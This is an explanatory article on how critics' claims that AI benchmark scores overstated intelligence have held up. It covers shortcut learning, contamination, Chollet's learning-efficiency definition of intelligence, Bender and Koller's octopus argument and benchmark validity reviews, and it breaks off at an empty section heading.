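# Skeptics' claims that benchmark gains overstated AI intelligence, and how they fared

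## What the critics said about benchmark scores, 2018 to 2024

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Between about 2018 and 2024, scores on the best-known benchmarks rose quickly, and on some of them AI systems outscored the people who had taken the same tests. Much of the field treated the rise as progress toward machines that understand language or see as people do, but a sizable group of researchers objected. Some thought that the tests gave away their answers, some that the systems had memorized material or learned a narrow trick, and some that no test of this kind could show intelligence. Many of these objections included or implied a prediction about what later systems would fail to do, and as of December 2026 there is evidence on a good number of those predictions.

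### How a benchmark works

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a typical benchmark into four parts: a problem, a dataset split into a training set and a test set, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks systems by score. Developers may use the training set however they like, but a system is scored only on its answers to the test set, which is held out so that the system has not seen those items before.

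The metric is often accuracy, the share of test items that the system gets right. Accuracy means little without the chance level, the score expected from blind guessing. With three equally common answers, chance is about 33%, so a system that scores 67% is only halfway between guessing and a perfect score. A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, was saturated long ago, and current methods reach about 99.87%.

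Benchmarks began as a check on exaggerated claims. DARPA, the US defense research agency, had spent years funding work on translation and object recognition by researchers who confidently promised results. In the late 1980s it adopted shared data and held-out tests to find out whether they were making progress.

There is sound statistics behind the idea. Let f be a system, x an item, y its correct answer and ℓ the penalty for a wrong one. The average error on n test items,

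R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

estimates the expected error R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average that the system would show on an endless supply of further items from the same source. The estimate is good if the test items played no part in building the system, if they are independent draws from a single source, and if there are enough of them. Nothing in this says how the system will do on items from anywhere else.

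### Why a high score can mislead

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy example. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned the shapes' positions rather than their appearance.

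The layout in those pictures is an artifact, an accidental pattern in a dataset that gives away the right answer. The network learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the benchmark but fails when the artifact is absent. An ordinary held-out test cannot expose a shortcut because developers usually make the test set by randomly splitting one pool of data, which leaves the artifact in both parts. Exposing it takes a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system trained on and the data it is now given. Researchers can create one with a perturbed test, in which they alter the items so that a shortcut or a memorized answer no longer works. They can also run a partial-input test, in which they withhold something the system should need, such as the passage that a question is about. A high score without the passage suggests that the system is relying on a shortcut.

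Language models brought a second problem, known as contamination. Their developers train them on huge quantities of web text, which may include test items or close copies of them. Contamination breaks the condition that the test items play no part in building the system. Moritz Hardt, in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, compares it to exam preparation. The weaker of two models may score higher because it was better prepared for the test.

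### The tasks that recur

Critics drew much of their early evidence from natural language inference, a task in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. "Two girls are racing bicycles down a hill" entails "Some people are outdoors", contradicts "Everyone is asleep", and leaves "The girls are sisters" open. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the main early dataset, SNLI, which has 570,152 such pairs. The three answers occur about equally often, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows, so random guessing gets about a third right. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences, and their habits left patterns in the data. For instance, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural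 Language Inference Data* that negation tended to go with contradiction.

In reading comprehension, the system answers questions about a passage. Crowd workers built the SQuAD dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) by writing questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlighting each answer in the text. In image classification, the system identifies what a photograph shows, and ImageNet was the central benchmark for a decade. Grade-school math benchmarks, chiefly GSM8K, consist of short word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid.

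### From BERT to the first reasoning models

In October 2018 Google introduced BERT, a model first trained to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned, or trained further, on each benchmark's own training set. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, reported 80.5 on GLUE, a bundle of language tasks on which OpenAI's earlier model had scored 72.8, and 86.7% on MultiNLI, a more varied successor to SNLI. On SQuAD, an ensemble of seven BERT models, trained with extra data, scored 93.2 on a measure of overlap with the reference answers. The human baseline, meaning the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark under stated conditions, was 91.2. Fine-tuning gave critics grounds for doubt, because a system trained on a benchmark's own examples can learn that benchmark's artifacts.

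OpenAI's researchers made the same complaint when they introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote that the scores of fine-tuned models, even at nominally human level, "may exaggerate actual performance on the underlying task". They skipped fine-tuning and put a few worked examples in the prompt instead. GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, where the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. It added two-digit numbers perfectly, but got three-digit sums right 80.2% of the time and four-digit sums about a quarter of the time. This decline could suggest that GPT-3 had memorized sums, so the researchers searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found 17. Memorizing those exact sums could not explain the score, but the model plainly had no dependable method for adding.

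GPT-4's release in March 2023 shifted the comparison to exams written for people. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and 92.0% on GSM8K, and notes that the model's pre-training data included part of the GSM8K training set. The most widely repeated figure was a score at about the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam. Eric Martínez recalculated that percentile against other groups of test-takers. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarizes his results as placing GPT-4 at the 68th percentile among people who sat the exam in July and in the bottom half of qualified attorneys. OpenAI's report also lists a competitive programming rating below the 5th percentile.

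Eighteen months later that weakness had largely gone. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first reasoning model, a type that developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of steps before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile in competitive programming. On AIME, a mathematics contest for top American high school students, it solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, the company's previous leading model. The report adds that GSM8K and a harder set called MATH no longer distinguished the best models from one another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that in December 2024 a preview of o1's successor, o3, scored 75.7% on the grid puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computation. GPT-3 had scored zero on them and GPT-4o 5%.

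### Four claims that critics ran together

The inflation claim is that artifacts, shortcuts or contamination pushed a particular score above what the system's real ability would earn. Du, He and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* that models had to some extent "solved the dataset rather than the underlying task". Six years after BERT, Bihani and Rayz (2024) were still making this claim about language-understanding tests in *Learning Shortcuts*, largely using evidence from BERT-like models.

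The much bolder incapacity claim is that a kind of system cannot acquire the ability in question, however much data or computing power its makers add. Critics can easily move from claiming inflation to claiming incapacity without noticing. Du and colleagues' survey is mostly a careful catalog of shortcuts and remedies, but they also raise the possibility that training on large bodies of text is an inadequate method for tasks that need deeper understanding. Evidence that a model relied on shortcuts in one dataset only weakly supports that idea. ARC Prize argued more specifically that models like GPT-4 store millions of small procedures and fetch the one that fits, so they cannot put together a new procedure for a new problem, and that making them bigger would not help.

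The measurement claim is that benchmarks do not measure intelligence or any other general ability, even when a system earns its score honestly. This claim concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares a finite dataset meant to represent "language understanding" to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book. The museum promises to hold everything in the world, but Grover finds only a handful of arbitrary rooms. The paper argues that the makers of such datasets similarly collected whatever tasks were at hand, without a theory of the ability to guide them. It does not deny that benchmarks are useful for narrower purposes.

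The transfer claim is that a score will not carry over to useful work. *Caveat Lector* (2024), on language models in legal practice, calls GPT-4's bar exam result impressive but holds that passing the exam gives little idea of how the model would handle a client's real problem. Sometimes a score fails to transfer because the model learned a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on scans from familiar hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones, because it had learned to recognize the hospital. A score that doesn't depend on shortcuts can still fail to transfer if the work has parts that the test leaves out.

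Defenders of benchmarks can accept much of this criticism. Hardt writes that the standard criticisms are all true, but points out that in the ImageNet years the ranking of models generally carried over from one dataset to another, even though accuracy figures did not. A leaderboard could therefore track real improvement even if every score on it was too high. Hardt does not make the same argument for language models, whose rankings depend on what data each model was trained on and which tasks a benchmark averages together.

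An invented example shows why an inflated score does not prove that models of the same design cannot learn the task. Suppose a test of 1,000 items describes train journeys and asks whether the traveler will make the connection. Half the answers are yes. The test writers carelessly put the word "delayed" into 400 of the 500 journeys that fail and into none that succeed. A model that answers no whenever it sees "delayed", and yes otherwise, gets 900 items right. A critic rewrites the items so that the word is equally common in both groups, and the model's score falls to chance, 50%. The critic has shown that the 90% was inflated. If the critic also predicts that models of this design will never read a timetable, that is a separate claim, and it is proved wrong the following year when a larger model of the same design scores 95% on the rewritten test. The old 90% is still worthless as a measure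 of the old model. Nobody has yet checked whether the new model can help travelers at a station, who may forget to say which train they are on.

### Borne out, overtaken or unresolved

A claim is borne out if later evidence supports it, overtaken if later evidence contradicts it, and unresolved if the evidence does not settle it. What counts as evidence varies by claim.

A claim that a benchmark score overstated a system's ability needs evidence about that system and that benchmark. The best test removes the suspected artifact, keeps the questions as hard as before, and checks whether the system's score drops while people's scores do not. If the system keeps its score, the claim fails. A stronger model's success years later is not evidence for or against the claim.

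A claim that a kind of system cannot do something has to be tested against later models. One clear success refutes it, provided that the system is of the kind the critic named and that neither shortcuts nor memorized answers could have produced the result. Failure is weaker evidence, because a failure in 2022 is little guide to what systems can do in 2026. If systems keep failing as they improve in other ways, the claim is supported, but only provisionally. The hard cases are those where it is unclear which systems the claim covers. ARC Prize treated o3's success as a break with the older language models, and so not as a refutation of what it had said about them. That defense is harder to make for someone who had predicted that no language model would solve such puzzles, since o3 is a language model that writes out its reasoning. A critic's wording before the result therefore has to count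 for more than the explanation afterward.

A high score cannot by itself overturn a measurement claim, because the critic disputes what the score means. Indirect evidence can still bear on the claim. For example, ARC Prize reported that o3 did well on a test but failed at things that should be easy for anyone who passed it. Part of the dispute is about what "intelligence" should mean, and that part may stay unresolved whatever the systems do. A transfer claim is easier to settle, but it requires measurements of actual work, such as how long a job took or whether anyone used the result, rather than another exam.

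## Chollet's argument that skill on a task is not intelligence

Raji and colleagues objected in 2021 that benchmark makers had gathered tasks without a theory of the ability they hoped to measure. François Chollet, a Google engineer best known for the programming library Keras, had already published such a theory in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that even a score obtained without cheating can reveal little about intelligence, because it records what a system can do but not how much built-in knowledge and training it needed.

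### How developers buy skill

Chollet's standard example is chess. People reasonably think of a strong human player as intelligent, since the player must have learned chess with abilities that are useful for other things too. Many early AI researchers made the same inference about machines. But IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do nothing except play chess, and Chollet attributes the intelligence behind its win to its engineers.

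A developer can make a machine skilled at a task without making it any better at learning. The developer can write the knowledge in, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or supply so many examples that nearly every situation the system meets resembles one it has stored. With enough examples, even a lookup table would do. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, runs his tests. Its *ARC-AGI Series* explains that unlimited built-in knowledge or data lets developers "buy" skill, which hides how well the system itself generalizes. In a 2025 talk summarized in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet compared skill to a road network and intelligence to the ability to build new roads.

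Few researchers would deny that developers can raise a system's skill at a task by adding training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet's conclusion that intelligence must therefore be something other than skill is contested.

### Levels of generalization

Chollet's alternative is based on generalization, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. He counts a situation as fully new only if the system has not encountered it and the developers did not anticipate it. If the developers foresaw the situation and built in a response, the system deserves little credit for handling it, even if it had never encountered it before.

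The lowest level of Chollet's scale is systems with no generalization, such as a tic-tac-toe program that works through every possible game. Local generalization means handling new instances of a familiar task. For example, an image classifier trained on thousands of cats and dogs can label a photograph it has not seen. Ordinary held-out test sets measure this level. Broad generalization covers a whole category of tasks, including circumstances nobody planned for. A household robot would need it to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with what the system has encountered before, and Chollet's only examples in 2019 were living things. He thought that machine learning had achieved local generalization and that researchers were just starting on broad generalization.

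### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. He formalizes this using algorithmic information theory, in which H(s) is the length of the shortest program that prints the string s on some fixed computer, and H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that prints s when it also receives r. A string of a million zeros has a very small H because a few instructions can print it, whereas a string of a million random digits has a large H.

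In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is

I = average over tasks T in the scope of [ w · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ],

where the sum runs over every curriculum C that brings the system up to the required skill. Write Sol for the shortest program that performs the task at that skill, S₀ for the system before training, and Sₜ for the system at step t of training.

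- The **scope** is the set of tasks on which the comparison takes place. Each task has a required skill level θ and a weight w for how much the evaluator values reaching it.
- A **curriculum** is the sequence of situations and feedback that the system receives in training, and p(C) is its probability.
- **Generalization difficulty**, GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, S₀) / H(Sol), is the fraction of the solution that remains to be found by someone who already has the initial system and TrainSol, the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training material. If it is 0, whatever works in training also works in the test. If it is close to 1, the training solution is almost no help.
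- **Priors**, P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | S₀)] / H(Sol), are the fraction of the solution that the system contained at the start.
- **Experience**, E, adds up over all steps the information about the solution that was in the data dₜ and not yet in the system, H(Sol | Sₜ) − H(Sol | Sₜ, dₜ), and divides the total by H(Sol).

In Chollet's measure, only information relevant to the task counts against a system. Built-in knowledge of poetry doesn't lower its intelligence score if the task is chess, and neither does seeing a fact again after absorbing it.

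Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems learn an unfamiliar card game from the same practice hands until each wins 90% of its matches. The shortest strategy that wins this often is 1,000 bits long. System A's developers knew similar games and built in 800 of those bits, but A forgets some facts and has to receive them again, so it takes in 1,200 bits of relevant experience. System B starts with 100 of the bits and takes in 900 bits of relevant experience. For simplicity, the example has one task and one curriculum, with w and p(C) equal to 1.

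| Invented figures | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill, θ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Priors, P | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Experience, E | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Generalization difficulty, GD | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| θ · GD / (P + E) | 0.045 | 0.45 |

A and B would tie on a leaderboard, but B is ten times as intelligent by Chollet's measure. A factor of two comes from the denominator, because A used twice as much information in total. The remaining factor of five comes from generalization difficulty. A had to supply only 100 bits beyond the training solution and the knowledge its developers had built in, whereas B had to supply 500. Built-in knowledge therefore lowers A's result twice, by raising P and by lowering GD.

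### Why nobody computes it

Nobody can fill in that table except in an invented example, because H is uncomputable. No program can take an arbitrary string and return the length of the shortest program that prints it. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), the logician Yuri Gurevich shows that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of H. A file compressor can put an upper limit on H for a given string, but it cannot show how far below that limit the true value lies.

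Gurevich also shows that the choice of programming language can dominate the result. Switching languages changes H by at most a constant, which theorists usually ignore, but Chollet divides one H by another, and adding a constant to both changes the ratio. In Gurevich's example, the remaining part of a solution takes 1 bit and the whole takes 100, so the generalization difficulty is 0.01. In a second language, every length is greater by 1,000,000 bits, and the ratio becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or nearly 1, although the task is the same. Gurevich grants that fixing one language with little built-in information would remove the ambiguity, but H would still be uncomputable. He thinks the mathematics works as inspiration rather than as a foundation, though he likes the idea behind it and finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is at least one sign of intelligence.

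*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) measured a cruder version of the learning efficiency Chollet describes. It froze the weights of several leading models and had them play chess, Go and Hex in repeated rounds. Between rounds, each model revised a store of notes, strategies and small programs for its next instance to use. The paper then divided the gain on separate test games by the dollars spent on learning, up to the point where improvement leveled off. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level of play but gained only 57 percentage points per $1,000, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298. In current systems, then, the more skilled model is not always the more efficient learner. GPT-5.6 Sol was not efficient at every game, though. In NetHack, a long dungeon-exploration game, its average score fell from about 570 to 420 over forty rounds. The measure also depends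 on what providers charge, and it does not account for what a model learned about board games before the experiment.

Chollet's formula ignores how much computation a system uses. A short program that tried every possible strategy for a billion years might need hardly any priors or experience, and it would then score as extremely intelligent. Chollet acknowledges the omission in the 2019 paper and lists efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions.

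### A human yardstick

Somebody has to choose the scope of tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had tried to avoid this choice in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments. They weight each environment by 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest description, so that simple environments count most. K is the same quantity as H and is uncomputable for the same reason.

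Chollet rejects the idea of universal intelligence. No learner beats the rest when performance is averaged over every conceivable problem, so any real intelligence must be specialized, including human intelligence. For example, people are very good at finding short routes through a set of points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, a mathematically similar problem, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. Chollet concludes that a useful test should explicitly compare machines with people, on tasks that people can do and from a similar starting point. For that starting point he uses what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the concepts that people have at birth or acquire very early: objects, agents with goals, numbers, and elementary geometry. ARC-AGI, the grid-puzzle test he introduced in the same paper, is meant to require only this knowledge.

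These choices are judgments, and critics have questioned them. Psychologists' list of core systems may be wrong; Gurevich notes a possible fifth, for reasoning about social partners. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that learning efficiency is centered on humans, is inexact because "learning well" can mean different things for a person and a machine, and assumes a constant rate of learning. A learner that is slow for an hour and fast afterward will rank low or high depending on the level of skill the evaluator requires. Chollet's formula requires the evaluator to state that level but provides no basis for choosing it. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whose reply Gurevich prints, asks what real-world phenomenon the model is supposed to capture, given how many things people call intelligence.

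Chollet can accept most of this, because he never claimed that his measure of intelligence did not depend on a point of view. But under that measure, a machine that learned slowly on human puzzles and quickly on protein structures would count as unintelligent solely because of the chosen scope.

### Whether efficiency matters for forecasting

Other critics focus on capability because they care about what AI will do to the world. Sohl-Dickstein, Dafoe and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, propose grading progress toward artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by how well systems perform and over how wide a range of tasks. One of their principles is to judge capabilities rather than mechanisms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses two variables to model whether AI could accelerate its own development, the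 share of research tasks that AI has automated and the useful output per unit of computation when a trained model is running. Neither variable measures how much data the model needed to learn those tasks. A translator who loses work to an AI system loses the same income however much text the system learned from.

ARC Prize replies that automating most economically valuable work is a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. According to The Decoder, Chollet traces the disagreement to two founders of the field. Marvin Minsky thought of AI as machines doing tasks that people already do, while John McCarthy thought of it as machines solving problems they had not been prepared for. Chollet sides with McCarthy. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) also questions the practical argument for ignoring how a system works, because "useful" always means useful to someone.

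Singh and colleagues' experiment gives Chollet's argument some empirical support. GPT-5.6 Sol began below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at the three board games and finished above it, so a forecast based on starting skill would have ranked them wrongly. The capability view is strongest over short periods and for tasks that developers have decided to train for, and weaker for work that changes faster than anyone can collect examples of it.

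More evidence will not settle which definition of "intelligence" is right. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares Chollet's definition with a performance-based one and a psychometric one, and concludes that they describe different quantities rather than estimate the same one. He then examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported that claim only under the performance-based definition.

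### What could prove Chollet wrong

Chollet defines intelligence as learning efficiency and limits its scope to human tasks. No result can refute these choices because they are definitions, so a critic can only argue that others would be more useful. Chollet has also made predictions about what AI systems will and will not do, which can turn out to be wrong.

In the talk abstract *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) asserted that large-scale pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, "has plateaued on true generalization". He contrasted it with test-time adaptation, in which a system changes its state while working on a problem, for instance by writing a new program or a long chain of reasoning. If he is right, larger models that only apply what they learned in pretraining should keep failing at novel tasks, and models that adapt should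 improve. The improvement of reasoning models on ARC-AGI fits the second prediction, but it does not show that pretraining had stopped contributing, because those models were pretrained too.

Chollet also predicted what success on ARC-AGI would mean. In 2019 he expected that people could program a human-level solver, by showing it a few demonstrations, to do a wide range of tasks that require humanlike fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without stored knowledge. Once systems had passed the first version of the test, he claimed much less for it. In remarks that Willison (2025) quotes, he called it the most basic test possible and wrote that passing shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but little about how much. Both statements may be true of different levels of performance, but the later one is much harder to contradict.

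ARC Prize's clearest prediction was about efficiency. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no instructions, it hypothesized that AI would continue to need more actions than people to work out an unfamiliar environment. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported that in September 2026 the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Counting actions measures something close to E in Chollet's formula, but it leaves out P, which would include anything relevant that the model had learned in training.

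In that report ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that people can learn, with the same efficiency. It does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and it notes that the games are narrow in scope and format, with deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. By contrast, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared after the model's release that "AGI has arrived" without specifying a definition or test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). ARC Prize does have a definition, but no finite test can confirm that a system can learn "any skill". It offered a practical sign in December 2024, when it wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Its ideas for the next benchmarks include recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, which are not easy for ordinary people.

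## Arguments about meaning, generality and measurement

Chollet's objection concerns how a system acquired its skill. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller objected to concluding from a language model's high scores that it understands language. In their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), they argue that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

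They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language. This relation consists of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding e means recovering i. They define a language model as a system that learns only by predicting strings, so its training data contains many expressions but no intents. More text only adds more expressions, which is why they think the quantity of text is irrelevant.

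### The octopus and the bear

Their best-known illustration is a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and message each other through an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and over time learns to predict how B will respond to A. Then it cuts the cable and replies to A in B's place.

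Bender and Koller expect O to reply convincingly at first, because A and B mostly chat about their days, and small talk only has to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks for suggestions. O does not know what a coconut or a rope is. It may have noticed that B tended to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept that reply, but only because she takes O for a person and supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. O cannot help, because it would have to connect words to objects and invent something.

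Bender and Koller's argument goes further than John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Searle assumed that the answers would be flawless but denied that they showed understanding. Bender and Koller predict that the answers will go wrong, writing that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test".

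They tried the bear problem on GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. One completion recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and another recommended strapping the sticks to one's chest. They also gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never produced eight. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". They also considered a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs. They thought it plainly unfair to ask it to run a program, since nothing in its data shows what programs do.

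### How later models did

The prediction about arithmetic had failed before the paper appeared at a conference in July 2020. In May, GPT-3, which learned purely by predicting text, was getting most three-digit sums right, far more than it could have memorized. The later success of o1 in competitive programming would be hard to explain without some ability to work out what code does when it runs. Today's chatbots also give sensible advice about bears, sticks and catapults, though the advice about bears is weaker evidence than the sums because the web contains plenty of it.

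Bender and Koller can reply that most of these systems learned from more than form. They explicitly exclude models trained on text paired with photographs, or even on inference datasets, where labels state how two sentences are related. Their definition also excludes o1, which was trained by reinforcement learning, but it includes GPT-3.

Before publication, colleagues raised the hardest case for Bender and Koller's argument. The code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with its expected outputs, so a model could learn what Java means from the text alone. Bender and Koller accept this but count the tests as partial grounding, a link to something beyond form. They add that developers would have to equip the learner to recognize the tests, though nobody equipped GPT-3 to recognize worked sums. If ordinary text already contains this much grounding, the argument may be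 valid but not apply to any large model yet built. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report from Stanford, makes a similar point. It accepts that the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment lacks crucial information, but denies that models trained on broad data must lack it, since that depends on what the data includes.

Text-trained models have since done what the argument predicted they would fail to do, leaving only its philosophical claim about what meaning is.

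### Whether success would show understanding

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) strengthens the thought experiment so that the people on the islands never notice the octopus. On this account, the octopus's messages still have no meaning of their own, because the readers supply it all. No test score could refute or support this version. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects that the octopus test, if used to decide whether a system understands, has severe drawbacks much like those of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

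Other replies question the definition of meaning. The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished a word's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the octopus lacks meaning if meaning is only reference, but that a language model's representations can arguably carry something like sense. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the thought experiment is most forceful if representing the world requires causal or informational contact with it. Some philosophers think something could also represent the world by sharing its structure. A map represents a city partly because its marks are arranged like the streets, and someone could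 in principle draw it from written directions.

In a 2022 survey, 480 people working on natural language processing split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense; 51% agreed that it could. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) uses that result to introduce the arguments on both sides. Those who credit the models with understanding point to benchmark scores and to the view that a word's meaning comes from its role among other concepts. Their opponents reply that a model can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt a tickle. They also cite people's tendency to see a mind behind fluent text, known as the Eliza effect after a 1960s chatbot.

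Mitchell and Krakauer's own main point is that high test scores may not show humanlike understanding. BERT came close to human performance at picking the statement that fits an argument, then fell to chance when researchers removed a giveaway pattern of words such as "not". Language models with hundreds of billions of parameters can absorb far subtler patterns, so they might score almost perfectly on any test built for people without understanding as people do. This is a good reason for caution about a particular score, but as a general rule it would make every success worthless as evidence. Mitchell and Krakauer recognize this problem, and ask whether it would still make sense to call such correlations "spurious" if they did everything that understanding does. They suggest that language models might have a new, nonhuman kind of understanding, while people rely on compact causal models that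 need little data. This contrast is close to Chollet's distinction between skill and efficient learning. Better scores are unlikely to settle the philosophical claim, which remains unresolved.

### The case against "general" benchmarks

Bender also co-wrote, with Raji and others, the 2021 paper that compared benchmarks to Grover's museum. That paper is about what datasets can measure rather than what models can learn. Its central concept is construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. This is hard to establish for "language understanding" because nobody can observe it directly and compare it with the test results. Psychologists have the same problem with personality and intelligence, so they look for indirect evidence. A test should cover the important parts of the ability, predict later performance, and agree more closely with other tests of the same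 ability than with tests of different ones.

Raji and colleagues examine how two famous benchmarks were made. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, called it an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Its makers took the categories almost unchanged from WordNet, a database of English words that linguists had compiled for other purposes, so its labels range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". About 45% of the images in the 2011 version came from the United States, and about 1% each from China and India. The objects tend to be in the middle of the frame, unlike most things people see.

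GLUE stands for "General Language Understanding Evaluation", but its creators chose the tasks by informally asking colleagues for ideas. They received 30 proposals and screened them largely for practical matters such as licensing and whether systems still had room to improve. The main tasks were all in English. Four were about inference, two about similarity and paraphrase, and two about single sentences. None dealt with pragmatics, the way context changes what a speaker means. The tasks also mixed knowledge of English with knowledge of the world, which has no natural boundary. Still, when a Microsoft model beat the human baseline on GLUE's successor in January 2021, the company called it "an important milestone toward general AI".

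Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can capture general ability, and that adding more tasks would not help. The finite size of datasets is not enough to support this conclusion, since pollsters can describe millions of voters from a sample of a thousand when they know which population they are sampling. But nobody has a list of all the tasks that make up language understanding, so nobody can say whether GLUE's tasks are a fair sample of them. They would keep benchmarks for well-defined practical tasks. For broader questions, they recommend systematically designed test suites, close study of errors, and experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each contributes.

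### What the validity reviews found

Later reviews suggest that these habits persisted. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences.

| Feature of the benchmark papers | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Definition contested, among papers that gave one | 47.8% |
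| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Taking questions from a convenient source can distort a result, as one of their examples shows. The writers of the AIME mathematics contest choose numbers that are easy to handle without a calculator, so a model's score on those questions is weak evidence of how well it would do with awkward numbers.

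*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from this review that many benchmarks are "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". The review does not support so strong a conclusion, because a paper that gives no evidence of validity may still describe a valid test, and the experts did not always agree. When two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

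Researchers have since begun testing validity directly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks 56 benchmarks to see whether scores correlate between benchmarks meant to measure similar things and diverge between those meant to measure different things. The method can expose serious problems in individual benchmarks, but vague definitions often made it hard to tell which benchmarks should agree. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) reviewed their own audit, which altered benchmark questions and checked whether scores changed. They found that technical choices readers couldn't see could create the conclusion. None of their results, from two models and five benchmarks, met their standard for confirming a finding.

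### Why scores rise together

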